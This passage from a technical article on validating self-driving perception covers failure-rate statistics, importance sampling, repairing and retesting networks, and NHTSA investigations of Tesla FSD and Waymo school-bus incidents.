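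For the stopped car, performance would cover the paired comparison of real and simulated approaches. Development process would cover matters such as how the team built and checked its camera model, and whether it repeats the checks after an update. Usage is easy to overlook, but a team can still get worthless evidence from a good simulator by misusing it, for instance by validating it in daylight and then citing its results for dusk.

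The specification can support evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements. It may also need updating to reflect current technology. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British self-driving software developer that contributed to the document, welcomed it and told Highways News that he looks forward to its covering "the latest advances in simulation methods".

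## From failures found to a failure rate

A team can confirm forty counterexamples on a test track and still not know whether its vehicles will hit a stopped car once a week or once a century. Assurance requires a failure rate because it involves comparing the vehicle's performance with that of human drivers on the same roads, one failure with another to decide which to repair first, and the risk with an agreed limit.

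### How often each situation occurs

Suppose a team sorts all encounters with a stopped car into kinds, such as "low sun, wet road, car mid-road". If $w_k$ is the share of real encounters that are of kind $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability that the vehicle fails in one of them, then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Tests supply the $p_k$. The shares $w_k$ make up the exposure distribution and have to come from other records.

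Some of these frequencies are easy to estimate. An astronomical formula gives the sun's height from the date, time and place in a fleet's driving logs, and the logged heading shows whether the sun was in front of the camera. Weather stations record rain and visibility. Traffic counts and breakdown records give a rough idea of how often cars stop in a lane. The lateral position of those cars is harder to estimate, because the obvious source is the object lists logged by the fleet's own vehicles. If the network tends to miss dark cars in the middle of the road, the logs will contain too few of them, and the team will underestimate how often the network faces a situation in which it tends to fail. Having people label a random sample of the raw recordings avoids most of this bias.

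The team also has to count how often conditions occur together, rather than multiply their separate shares. If 10% of driving is under a low sun and 10% is on wet roads, multiplication gives 1% for both. But rain clouds usually hide the sun, so the true share of driving towards a visible low sun on a wet road might be 0.3%, or more in a town where showers tend to clear at dusk. With ten parameters, most combinations will never appear in the logs, so the team has to merge them into broader groups or fit a statistical model.

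Even the total distance can be uncertain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) used public road, census and fatal-crash data to describe areas of four American cities, but it had to estimate the miles driven by interpolating between milestones that Waymo had announced. Its best estimate was 116 million miles, with a plausible range of 100 to 130 million. Across that range, the same crash reports give a rate of 4.8 to 6.3 crashes per million miles.

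### What a clean record proves

If every test is an independent random draw from the exposure distribution, and the vehicle fails each with probability $p$, the chance of passing all $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. To be able to reject a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, a team needs enough tests that a vehicle with that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $n$ gives

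$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(0.05)$ is very nearly −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 29,956 tests, or about 30,000. Conversely, $n$ tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below $3/n$.

This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the vehicle is that good, because that probability would also depend on what there was reason to believe before the tests. The standard is also hard to meet. A vehicle with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the claim, would still fail at least one of 30,000 tests about a quarter of the time. After one failure, the team can still support the same claim, but it needs about 47,000 tests in total. With two failures, it needs about 63,000.

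This bound requires tests drawn at random from the exposure distribution, so thirty thousand passed tests from a grid, or from a search that concentrated on low sun, do not give it.

### The 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to road testing, treating each mile as a test. The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the required distance without a death, 275 million miles, which would take 100 vehicles about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. For reported injuries, at 77 per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives just under 4 million miles.

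Those distances assume a perfect record. To measure a death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, over which roughly 96 people would die. Showing that the fleet is 20% better than human drivers would take at least 11 billion miles. Piazzoni, Vijay and colleagues cite this last figure in *Challenges in Virtual Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) as a reason to test in simulation.

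The human death rate has since risen. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022. A higher human rate is easier to beat, so the clean drive would shorten from 275 to 224 million miles.

### What robotaxi fleets have driven since

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and has been adding about 50 million a quarter. The table compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers, and includes an independent result from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises the IIHS study, which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis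 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo vehicles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's count) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury (Waymo's count) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo's count) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious enough to report to the police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

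Waymo's fleet has driven nearly 275 million miles, but it has not provided the demonstration that Kalra and Paddock described. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the current pace, the fleet would take about 55 years to drive 11 billion miles.

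The serious-injury result is nonetheless strong. The published percentages imply about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few events, chance matters a lot, but even the upper end of the 95% interval for a count of 3 is only about 9. Waymo could show this with far fewer than 11 billion miles because serious crashes are much more common than deaths, and because a 95% reduction is far easier to detect than a 20% one. (Waymo takes this category from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived, so the count may rise.)

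The human figures take more work than the robotaxi figures. Drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, its advantage would be about 74% instead of 82%. IIHS adjusted the robotaxi figures instead, keeping only the 22% of 736 crash reports from several companies that an ordinary driver would probably have reported. It could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that all companies together had driven about 300 million automated miles by the end of 2025, based on the average of two estimates of Waymo's share. Using only the lower estimate, 49%, would give about 350 million miles, and using only the higher one, 68%, would give about 250 million.

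Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for driverless and human-driven vehicles. This can reveal that one type makes up an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes, but not whether the fleet crashes more often, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

Exposure also affects these comparisons. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The overall figure of 3.77 is an average of five cities, weighted by Waymo's miles in each. Within a city, Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't do the same for the time of day, because the public figures for human mileage are annual averages. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling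 Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, so the same collisions will produce fewer injury crashes. Airbag deployments depend less on who is in the Waymo car, and they fell by as much as injuries did, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes critics who object that the average human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of good automatic braking. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. That is a fair thing to measure, but it is a different question from whether Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car.

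None of these figures is a perception failure rate. Waymo counts 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected from human drivers, but the table does not separate crashes in which a Waymo car hit a stopped vehicle from those in which another driver hit a stopped Waymo car. A team still needs tests to measure how often the network misses a stopped car.

### Importance sampling

Random tests spend most of their time on easy scenes. Importance sampling lets a tester draw difficult scenes more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. If $p(x)$ is now the real-world probability of scene $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester draws it, then multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure rate unchanged:

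$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int \mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,p(x)\,dx = \int \mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is an average over scenes drawn from $q$, so with $N$ tests the estimate is

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

A failure in a scene that the tester draws 250 times more often than it occurs in reality counts as 1/250 of a failure. The ideal $q$ would draw only failing scenes, each in proportion to its real frequency. The weight $p/q$ would then be the same for every test and equal to the failure rate, but constructing that $q$ requires already knowing the failure rate. In practice the tester builds an approximation from earlier failures, and must make sure that $q$ is above zero wherever a failure is possible. Otherwise the estimate omits some failures, and nothing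 in the results reveals the omission.

### A worked example with two strata

The simplest version, stratified sampling, splits the scenes into groups, tests each group separately and weights each group's results by how common it is. Suppose dim scenes with a car in the middle of the road make up 0.2% of encounters with a stopped car, and a team runs 1,000 random tests in that group and 1,000 in the remaining encounters.

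| Group | Share of encounters | Failures | Contribution to the rate | 95% upper limit on the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, car mid-road | 0.2% | 200 of 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00045 |
| Everything else | 99.8% | 0 of 1,000 | 0 | 0.003 |

The estimate is 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 4 failures in 10,000 encounters. Importance sampling gives the same answer. The team drew dim scenes half the time, so each of those failures has a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, and the estimate is 200 × 0.004 / 2,000 = 0.0004.

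Almost all the uncertainty is in the second row. A thousand tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 3 in 1,000, so the true total might be more than eight times the estimate. A single failure there would have had a weight of nearly 2 and raised the estimate from 0.0004 to 0.0014, adding more than twice as much as the 200 dim failures together.

The engineers would learn more about the overall failure rate by running their next tests in the ordinary scenes than in the dim group, where they found the failures. About 7,500 tests without a failure in the ordinary scenes would bring the second row's limit down to 0.0004. Another 10,000 tests in the dim group would only narrow the first row's contribution from 0.0004 ± 0.00005 to 0.0004 ± 0.000015, which would make no important difference. Finding failures and estimating their rate therefore require tests in different places, and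 a team that has only searched for failures knows very little about the ordinary 99.8%.

Plain random sampling would have been worse at finding the problem. Two thousand random tests would include about four dim scenes with a car in the middle of the road, and there would be a 45% chance of seeing no failures from this cause.

Judging a failure rate per encounter also requires converting it to a rate per mile. If the vehicle meets a stopped car in its lane once every ten miles (an assumption for illustration), and every failure causes a collision, a rate of 0.0004 per encounter means 40 collisions per million miles. Human drivers have about 4 police-reportable crashes of all kinds in that distance. Even 30,000 tests without a failure, which support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 encounters, would only support a limit of 10 collisions per million miles from this one cause.

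### Accelerated evaluation

In accelerated evaluation, researchers use such weighting to estimate a rate from fewer runs. The weight of a run is the product of the weights at each moment of the drive. If the tester makes another driver's behaviour 100 times more likely than in reality at three moments, the run has a weight of one in a million. If the tester alters every moment, a few runs can end up with almost all the weight, which makes the estimate useless.

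In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by using reinforcement learning to train the simulated vehicles around the ego vehicle. They removed the moments with no danger from the training data so that the rare informative ones were not swamped. The trained vehicles behave normally most of the time and do something dangerous when it is likely to matter. The team tested a real automated vehicle among simulated traffic on two test tracks and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At those factors, 275 million miles would be reduced to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

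The factor compares the method with ordinary sampling from the same traffic model, so it gives no information about dangers missing from that model. The other vehicles were simulated, so the experiment did not test whether a camera would have detected them.

Including perception takes more computation, since each run needs rendered sensor data, and is harder, since a network can fail in scenes that look harmless. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) bases the choice of disturbance on the system's current state, an approach that could apply to sensor errors as well as to traffic. Another option is to test the network on images alone, test the planner in simulated driving without images, and multiply the two failure rates. If the network loses track of the car for a dangerous length of time in 40% of dim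 approaches, and the planner then crashes in half of those, the failure rate in dim approaches is 20%. This figure is right only if the errors that the team feeds to the planner last as long and cluster in the same way as the network's real ones.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) takes the second route further, with a mathematical model of hazards at junctions that allows for an imperfect perception system and driving policy. Researchers can use such a model to calculate how much the accident rate would fall if perception improved, without simulating any images. But the inputs still include the perception system's failure probabilities, which somebody has to measure scene by scene.

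### What can make the rate wrong

If the 0.2% share of dim scenes in the worked example came from logs of summer driving, and the winter share is 0.4%, the rate doubles to 0.0008. Publishing the failure probability for each group as well as the total lets anyone recalculate the total for another season or city. The IIHS results show how much location can matter. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco, and 4% above in Austin, where the data covered few miles. A team that expects its exposure to shift can also calculate the rate for the worst mix of conditions it considers plausible and base its claim on that.

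It is just as easy to go wrong by counting frames as tests. At ten frames per second, 30,000 frames are 50 minutes of video, or perhaps 500 approaches of 60 frames each. If the frames within an approach tend to pass or fail together, the team has something closer to 500 independent tests, and the limit it can claim is 3/500, or 6 in 1,000, which is sixty times weaker than 1 in 10,000. For partial dependence, statisticians use an effective number of tests,

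$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

where $N$ is the number of frames, $m$ the number per approach and $r$ the correlation between frames in the same approach. With $r = 0.5$, the 30,000 frames are worth about 980 tests. Counting each approach once avoids the problem, though not completely. If a simulator has only five models of car, 30,000 random approaches to those five cars are weak evidence about a sixth.

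The zero-failure bound sets no limit on failures from conditions that nobody thought to test, such as flashing lights. Good–Turing estimation gives some idea of how often unseen conditions will arise. If a team sorts 10,000 logged encounters into types and 20 of the types occur exactly once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a type not yet in the log is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. That is five times the estimated failure rate in the worked example. The team can recognise a new type only if it recorded the feature that distinguishes it.

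Road mileage has an advantage here, because public roads contain unlisted conditions in their natural proportions. A condition that arises once in 100 million miles had about a 93% chance of appearing at least once in Waymo's 271 million miles. But the fleet has to be on the road to encounter such a condition, and it encounters only those that occur where it drives. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out that Waymo's figures come only from urban roads it had already mapped.

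The simulator's own errors carry over into the rate as well. If $s$ is the simulated failure rate, $a$ the share of simulated failures that are real, and $b$ the share of simulated passes that would fail on the road, then

$$P_{\text{real}} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

With $s$ = 0.0004 and $a$ = 5/8, the proportion that Fremont and colleagues found in their small track study, the simulated failures contribute 0.00025 to the failure rate. If one simulated pass in a thousand is false, the passes contribute 0.001, four times as much. A team can discount false alarms fairly easily, but showing by experiment that $b$ is below 0.0004 would take about 7,500 track runs without a failure, chosen at random from the simulated passes. Few teams could do that many, so they have to argue from the simulator's measured errors that a false pass is unlikely, which is weaker evidence than a count from track runs.

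When the developer releases new software, all earlier tests and miles, strictly speaking, describe only the old version. Repeating 30,000 simulated tests at one second each takes a little over eight hours. The team should draw new random scenes each time, because last month's scenes would overstate the performance of a network that engineers have retrained on last month's failures. On the road, even a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter needs about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and any release in that time restarts the count.

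Developers usually reply that a new version keeps most of the old one's behaviour. That is reasonable for a small change to the planner but less so for a retrained network, which may lose an ability that nobody thought to check. The old version's mileage can still provide some evidence about the new one if the team runs both on the same large random sample of scenes and examines every case where the old one passed and the new one fails. Waymo treats its crash statistics as a record of past performance and uses other methods to decide whether each release is ready before it goes on the road.

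## Repairing failures, restricting use and learning from the road

Suppose track tests confirm that, when the sun is less than 10° above the horizon, the network detects the stopped car from only 44 metres away, short of the 51 metres required at 72 km/h on a dry road. The team can respond in several ways and will often combine them, because a speed limit can take effect the same day, while a retrained network needs weeks of testing.

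| Response | What speaks for it | Evidence it then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network | Removes the weakness without new hardware | Fresh tests in low sun, and a check that nothing else got worse |
| Change or add a sensor | Radar still works in glare | How often both sensors fail together |
| Slow down in low sun | Quick, and easy to calculate | The shortest detection distances, not the average |
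| Remove low sun from the ODD | Ends the exposure at once | That the vehicle recognises the condition in time and can stop driving safely |
| Add a monitor for unfamiliar input | May catch conditions that nobody listed | Missed alarms, false alarms, and the time left after an alarm |

### Slower driving, extra sensors and a narrower ODD

The safe speed follows from the stopping distance. With a 0.5-second delay, 0.3 seconds for three confirming frames and 2 metres for position error, the vehicle can use a detection distance of 44 metres if

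$$0.8\,v + \frac{v^2}{2a} + 2 \le 44$$

On a dry road ($a$ = 6 m/s²) this gives 18.2 m/s, or 65 km/h, and on a wet road ($a$ = 4 m/s²) it gives 55 km/h. A small reduction in speed would therefore be enough if 44 metres is the worst case. If the network sometimes detects the car only at 20 metres, the dry-road limit drops to 38 km/h. If it sometimes fails to detect the car at all, slowing down makes the crash less severe but doesn't prevent it.

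A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If the camera and the radar each miss the car in one approach in 100, independently, both miss it in one in 10,000. But if spray from a lorry blinds both in one approach in 1,000, both miss the car at least ten times as often. The team also has to retest the software that combines the two sensors' data, because radar has its own difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge or a road sign.

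Excluding low sun from the ODD works well because the operator can calculate the sun's position before the trip. Fog can form on the way, so the vehicle needs a tested way to leave the road in fog even if its ODD excludes fog.

Waymo has used restrictions of this kind while working on repairs. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty vehicles came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The mistake was in the vehicle's response, so better detection would not have helped. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from fast roads that might flood. In early May it was still developing the permanent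 repair.

A developer also needs evidence before lifting a restriction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which Waymo vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles handled closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo says the vehicles prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The first repair seems to have addressed driving past ramp-closure signs but not driving between cones into lanes under construction.

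### Monitors that run while the vehicle drives

A runtime monitor checks the perception system during the trip. One type measures the image directly, for example its contrast or the share of blocked pixels. Another looks for unfamiliar input by comparing the numbers inside the network. If $h(x)$ is the list of internal features for the current image and $h(x_i)$ the list for training image $i$, the monitor raises an alarm when

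$$\min_i \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert > \tau$$

where the team chooses the threshold $\tau$. This can fail in just the cases that matter. If the network confuses a dark car with wet road, the internal features may look like those of an ordinary wet road, and the monitor stays silent.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose visibility is too poor in 200 of every 100,000 minutes of driving, and the monitor catches 95% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest. It would raise 190 correct alarms and 998 false ones. A driver who finds that five alarms in six are false will probably start to ignore them. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more of the minutes with poor visibility.

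An alarm also has to come early enough for the vehicle to stop. If a human driver takes 2 seconds to react at 72 km/h and then brakes at 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 73 metres. An alarm that sounds when the stopped car is 44 metres away comes too late for that driver to stop, although a system that brakes by itself might still stop in time.

### Turning failures into training images

Retraining the network on a few failed images helps little unless the team knows what the failures have in common. Suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated approaches fail in dim light with the car in the middle of the road. The tests were divided equally among the four combinations of a dark or lighter car and a wet or dry road.

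| Car | Road | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Wet | 160 of 250 | 64% |
| Dark | Dry | 22 of 250 | 9% |
| Light | Wet | 10 of 250 | 4% |
| Light | Dry | 8 of 250 | 3% |

The team needs training images of dark cars on wet roads. If it looked at one variable at a time, it would see that 91% of the failures involved a dark car and might collect images of dark cars on dry roads, which are seldom a problem. It also has to compare failure rates rather than counts, since a search run mostly on wet roads would find mostly wet-road failures even if the wet surface had no effect.

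*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) automated this process. Its generator pastes one to three cars, chosen from 36 models, onto one of 35 road photographs. A scene has 14 parameters: the background, three car models, a lateral position and a distance for each car, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The program draws a scene, runs the detector on it and keeps the image if the detector makes a mistake. Engineers then add those images to the training set, retrain the detector, and repeat the loop if they need more accuracy.

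A detected box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by more than half, and an image counted as wrong if precision or recall fell below 0.75. Each image had at most three cars, so missing one was enough to make the image wrong, since finding two of three gives a recall of 0.67. An image with three correct detections and one false one passed, because its precision was exactly 0.75.

The program records each failure in an "error table", along with the scene parameters and features a person would recognise, such as "forest" or "car seen from behind". Among unordered features, it looks for combinations that often occur together. For numerical parameters, it finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out. If the failures cover every lateral position but only a narrow band of brightness, that direction runs along lateral position, and the failures depend on brightness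 rather than lateral position. This is only a rough guide, because a parameter that varies widely but independently of the others can also seem to contribute little to the spread.

*VERIFAI* (2019), the toolkit paper, describes three ways to use the table of failures to get new images: draw failures at random, take those most similar to one another, or generate new scenes along the direction of greatest spread. The 2018 study also defined a distance between scenes, which a team can use to avoid adding hundreds of near copies. A different background or car model adds 1 to the distance, and moving a car or changing the brightness adds the size of the change on a scale of roughly 0 to 1.

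Dreossi and colleagues reported that training on counterexamples improved the detector more than the usual method of cropping, flipping or recolouring existing images. Their training and test images came from the same generator, so the comparison was fair but did not show whether the retrained detector would do better on real photographs.

Newer work has concentrated on that question. The *NeuralSRender* experiment showed that attempts to make simulated training images more realistic can raise or lower a detector's score on real photographs, so a team can't assume that more synthetic images will help. In a fair trial, the team would train one copy of the network with the counterexamples and another with the same number of random synthetic images, then test both on real recordings made in low sun. If the two copies do equally well, the search for failures did not improve the training.

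### Testing the retrained network

Almost any repair looks good when it is checked by rerunning the scenes that failed, because the network has now trained on those scenes and may have memorised them. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Old network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 failed scenes, now in the training set | 200 failures | 10 failures |
| 1,000 fresh scenes in dim light, car mid-road | 200 failures | 120 failures |
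| 7,500 fresh ordinary scenes | 0 failures | 6 failures |

In the first row, retraining appeared to repair 95% of the failures, but on new scenes of the same kind it repaired 40%. The result in the last row is worse. If dim scenes of this kind still make up 0.2% of encounters, the estimated failure rate more than doubles, from 0.0004 to 0.002 × 0.12 + 0.998 × 0.0008, or about 0.001.

Old failures can also disappear without any memorising. Suppose the engineers retrain the network on its original images, changing only the random numbers that start the training. The new copy still fails in 20% of dim scenes, but the old copy failed in only half of those scenes. Rerunning the 200 old failures would show 100 repaired, but it would miss another 100 scenes that used to pass and now fail.

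Fresh test scenes should use different car models and backgrounds from the training images, not just different random numbers. The team should also test just outside the region it repaired, since a network that has learned to cope with the sun at 25° may now fail at 29°. Some of the test images should be real, in case the network has learned to recognise something that appears only in simulated images.

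To find failures that a new software version introduces, a team keeps a fixed regression set of scenes that it runs on every version and never uses for training. Because the scenes stay the same, any change in the result comes from the software. The set should contain old failures, near misses and a large random sample of ordinary passes. If a new version fails on one in 1,000 of the scenes that used to pass, a random sample of 3,000 of those scenes has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Engineers who see the results every week will gradually tune the network to the set, so the team should replace part of it from time to time and still needs fresh scenes to estimate the failure rate.

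### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It perceives the road with cameras alone. In mid-2021, Tesla began phasing out radar and introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes of this kind in Tesla's records, and in each of those FSD had lost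 track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

In these cases, the cameras and network missed a vehicle, and the monitor that should have detected the poor view did not do so in time. Both are perception failures, and the records don't attribute either to the planner. NHTSA is also examining the warnings, including a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

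Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or to which vehicles. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to crashes going unreported, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the nine.

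The investigation has moved to the engineering analysis stage, which NHTSA (2026) says covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency still calls the defect "alleged". In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July with a reply due on 12 August, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and for the expected and actual fall in crash rate after each update. NHTSA asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a measure that appears often in the company's internal documents. It also asked about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

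For a tester, fog and glare at fixed levels are not enough. The simulated vehicle should drive from clear air into a fog bank or a dust cloud, with the place where visibility drops as a parameter, and the test should record when the monitor reacts. If $r$ is the distance at which the cameras could currently detect a car and $d$ the distance the vehicle and driver need to stop, a requirement on the monitor might be

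$$\Box\,\big(r < d \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,1]}\,\text{alert}\big)$$

or "whenever the cameras can't see far enough to stop, an alert follows within one second". A simulator can measure $r$ by repeating the same moment with a car placed at different distances. Nobody can do that on a real road.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after an event in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo vehicle came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and, after first stopping, turned left around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo said the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the vehicle's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around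 school buses?* If so, the vehicle detected the bus but not its signals, and driving around a bus with children beside it was a separate fault of behaviour.

The events in Austin had a different cause, at least at first. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo writes that its vehicles stopped or were stopping for a bus, then moved off too early. The software had wrongly determined that the vehicle was blocking the bus or another vehicle with priority, and drove on to clear the path. This was a fault in prediction and behaviour, so a detector with a perfect score would not have prevented it.

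The problem was also a regression that appeared with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what others will do. The feature for getting out of the way had existed before without causing it. A fixed set of closed-loop scenes with stopped buses might have revealed the problem, but only if the simulated bus stayed long enough for the vehicle to stop waiting. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions.

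The violations continued: CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported a 20th citation by 1 December, and Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reported 23 incidents by late January. The school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, which would have restricted its ODD by time of day. According to the district, Waymo refused. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had complied with the request.

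NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo vehicle that stopped for an oncoming bus on 12 January. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. The software had correctly detected a possible school bus with active signals, but its confidence was too low for it to act without the assistant's answer. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

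NHTSA is now examining whether the recall worked. On 9 November 2026, it announced a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that the agency closed its 2025 evaluation the same week. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later violations, so it is too early to attribute them all to perception or to the fault that Waymo corrected.

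Each of these cases depended on something that a list with distance, lateral position and weather would leave out.

| Event | Parameters to add | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla crashes | Where glare, fog or dust begins, and how quickly it thickens | Time between loss of visibility and alert |
| Bus in Atlanta | Angle of approach, and which signals are in view | Whether the vehicle stays behind the bus |
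| Austin, autumn 2025 | How long the bus stays, and who is waiting behind it | Any movement while the stop arm is out |
| Austin, 12 January | Remote answer (right, wrong or none) and its delay | Whether a wrong answer is enough to cause a violation |

### From a road event to a varied scene

The January event shows how a team can rebuild an event and vary it. The team first saves the sensor data, object lists, predicted paths, planned path, messages to the remote assistant and exact software version. It then builds the scene from the logs, the map and the bus's own cameras. Neural reconstruction can supply images close to the recorded path. According to the investigators, the road had two through-lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and a 35 mph limit. The road was dry and the weather was clear. The bus stood in the right westbound lane, and the Waymo vehicle faced it from the left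 eastbound lane.

Some important values are missing from the account and have to be calculated. It describes the lighting only as daylight, but at 7:55 a.m. on that date in Austin the sun was about 4 degrees above the horizon in the east-south-east, ahead of the eastbound vehicle and slightly to its right. Buildings may have blocked the sun, and the account contains no evidence that glare played a part, but a scene with the simulator's default midday sun would have ruled out glare without anyone noticing. Three cars also passed between the Waymo vehicle and the bus and may have briefly hidden the stop arms.

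Next, the team runs the original software in the rebuilt scene several times. If the simulated vehicle doesn't ask for help as the real one did, the scene is missing something, and varying it would be a waste of time. Once the simulation matches, the team changes one part of the system at a time to separate the effects of perception, behaviour and human error. It supplies the true state of the lights and stop arms to see whether the vehicle still needs to ask, and it changes the assistant's answer to "Yes" to see whether the vehicle then waits.

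The requirement should give a graded score. If $s$ is the distance the vehicle moves after stopping while a stop arm is out, then $0.5 - s$ metres allows it to creep half a metre and shows by how much a run fails. The team can then vary the scene outwards from the event:

| Parameter | On 12 January | Range to test |
|---|---|---|
| Sun height | About 4° | 0° to 50° |
| Approach to the bus | Oncoming, left lane | Oncoming in either lane, from behind, from a side street |
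| Other cars that pass the bus first | 4 | 0 to 6 |
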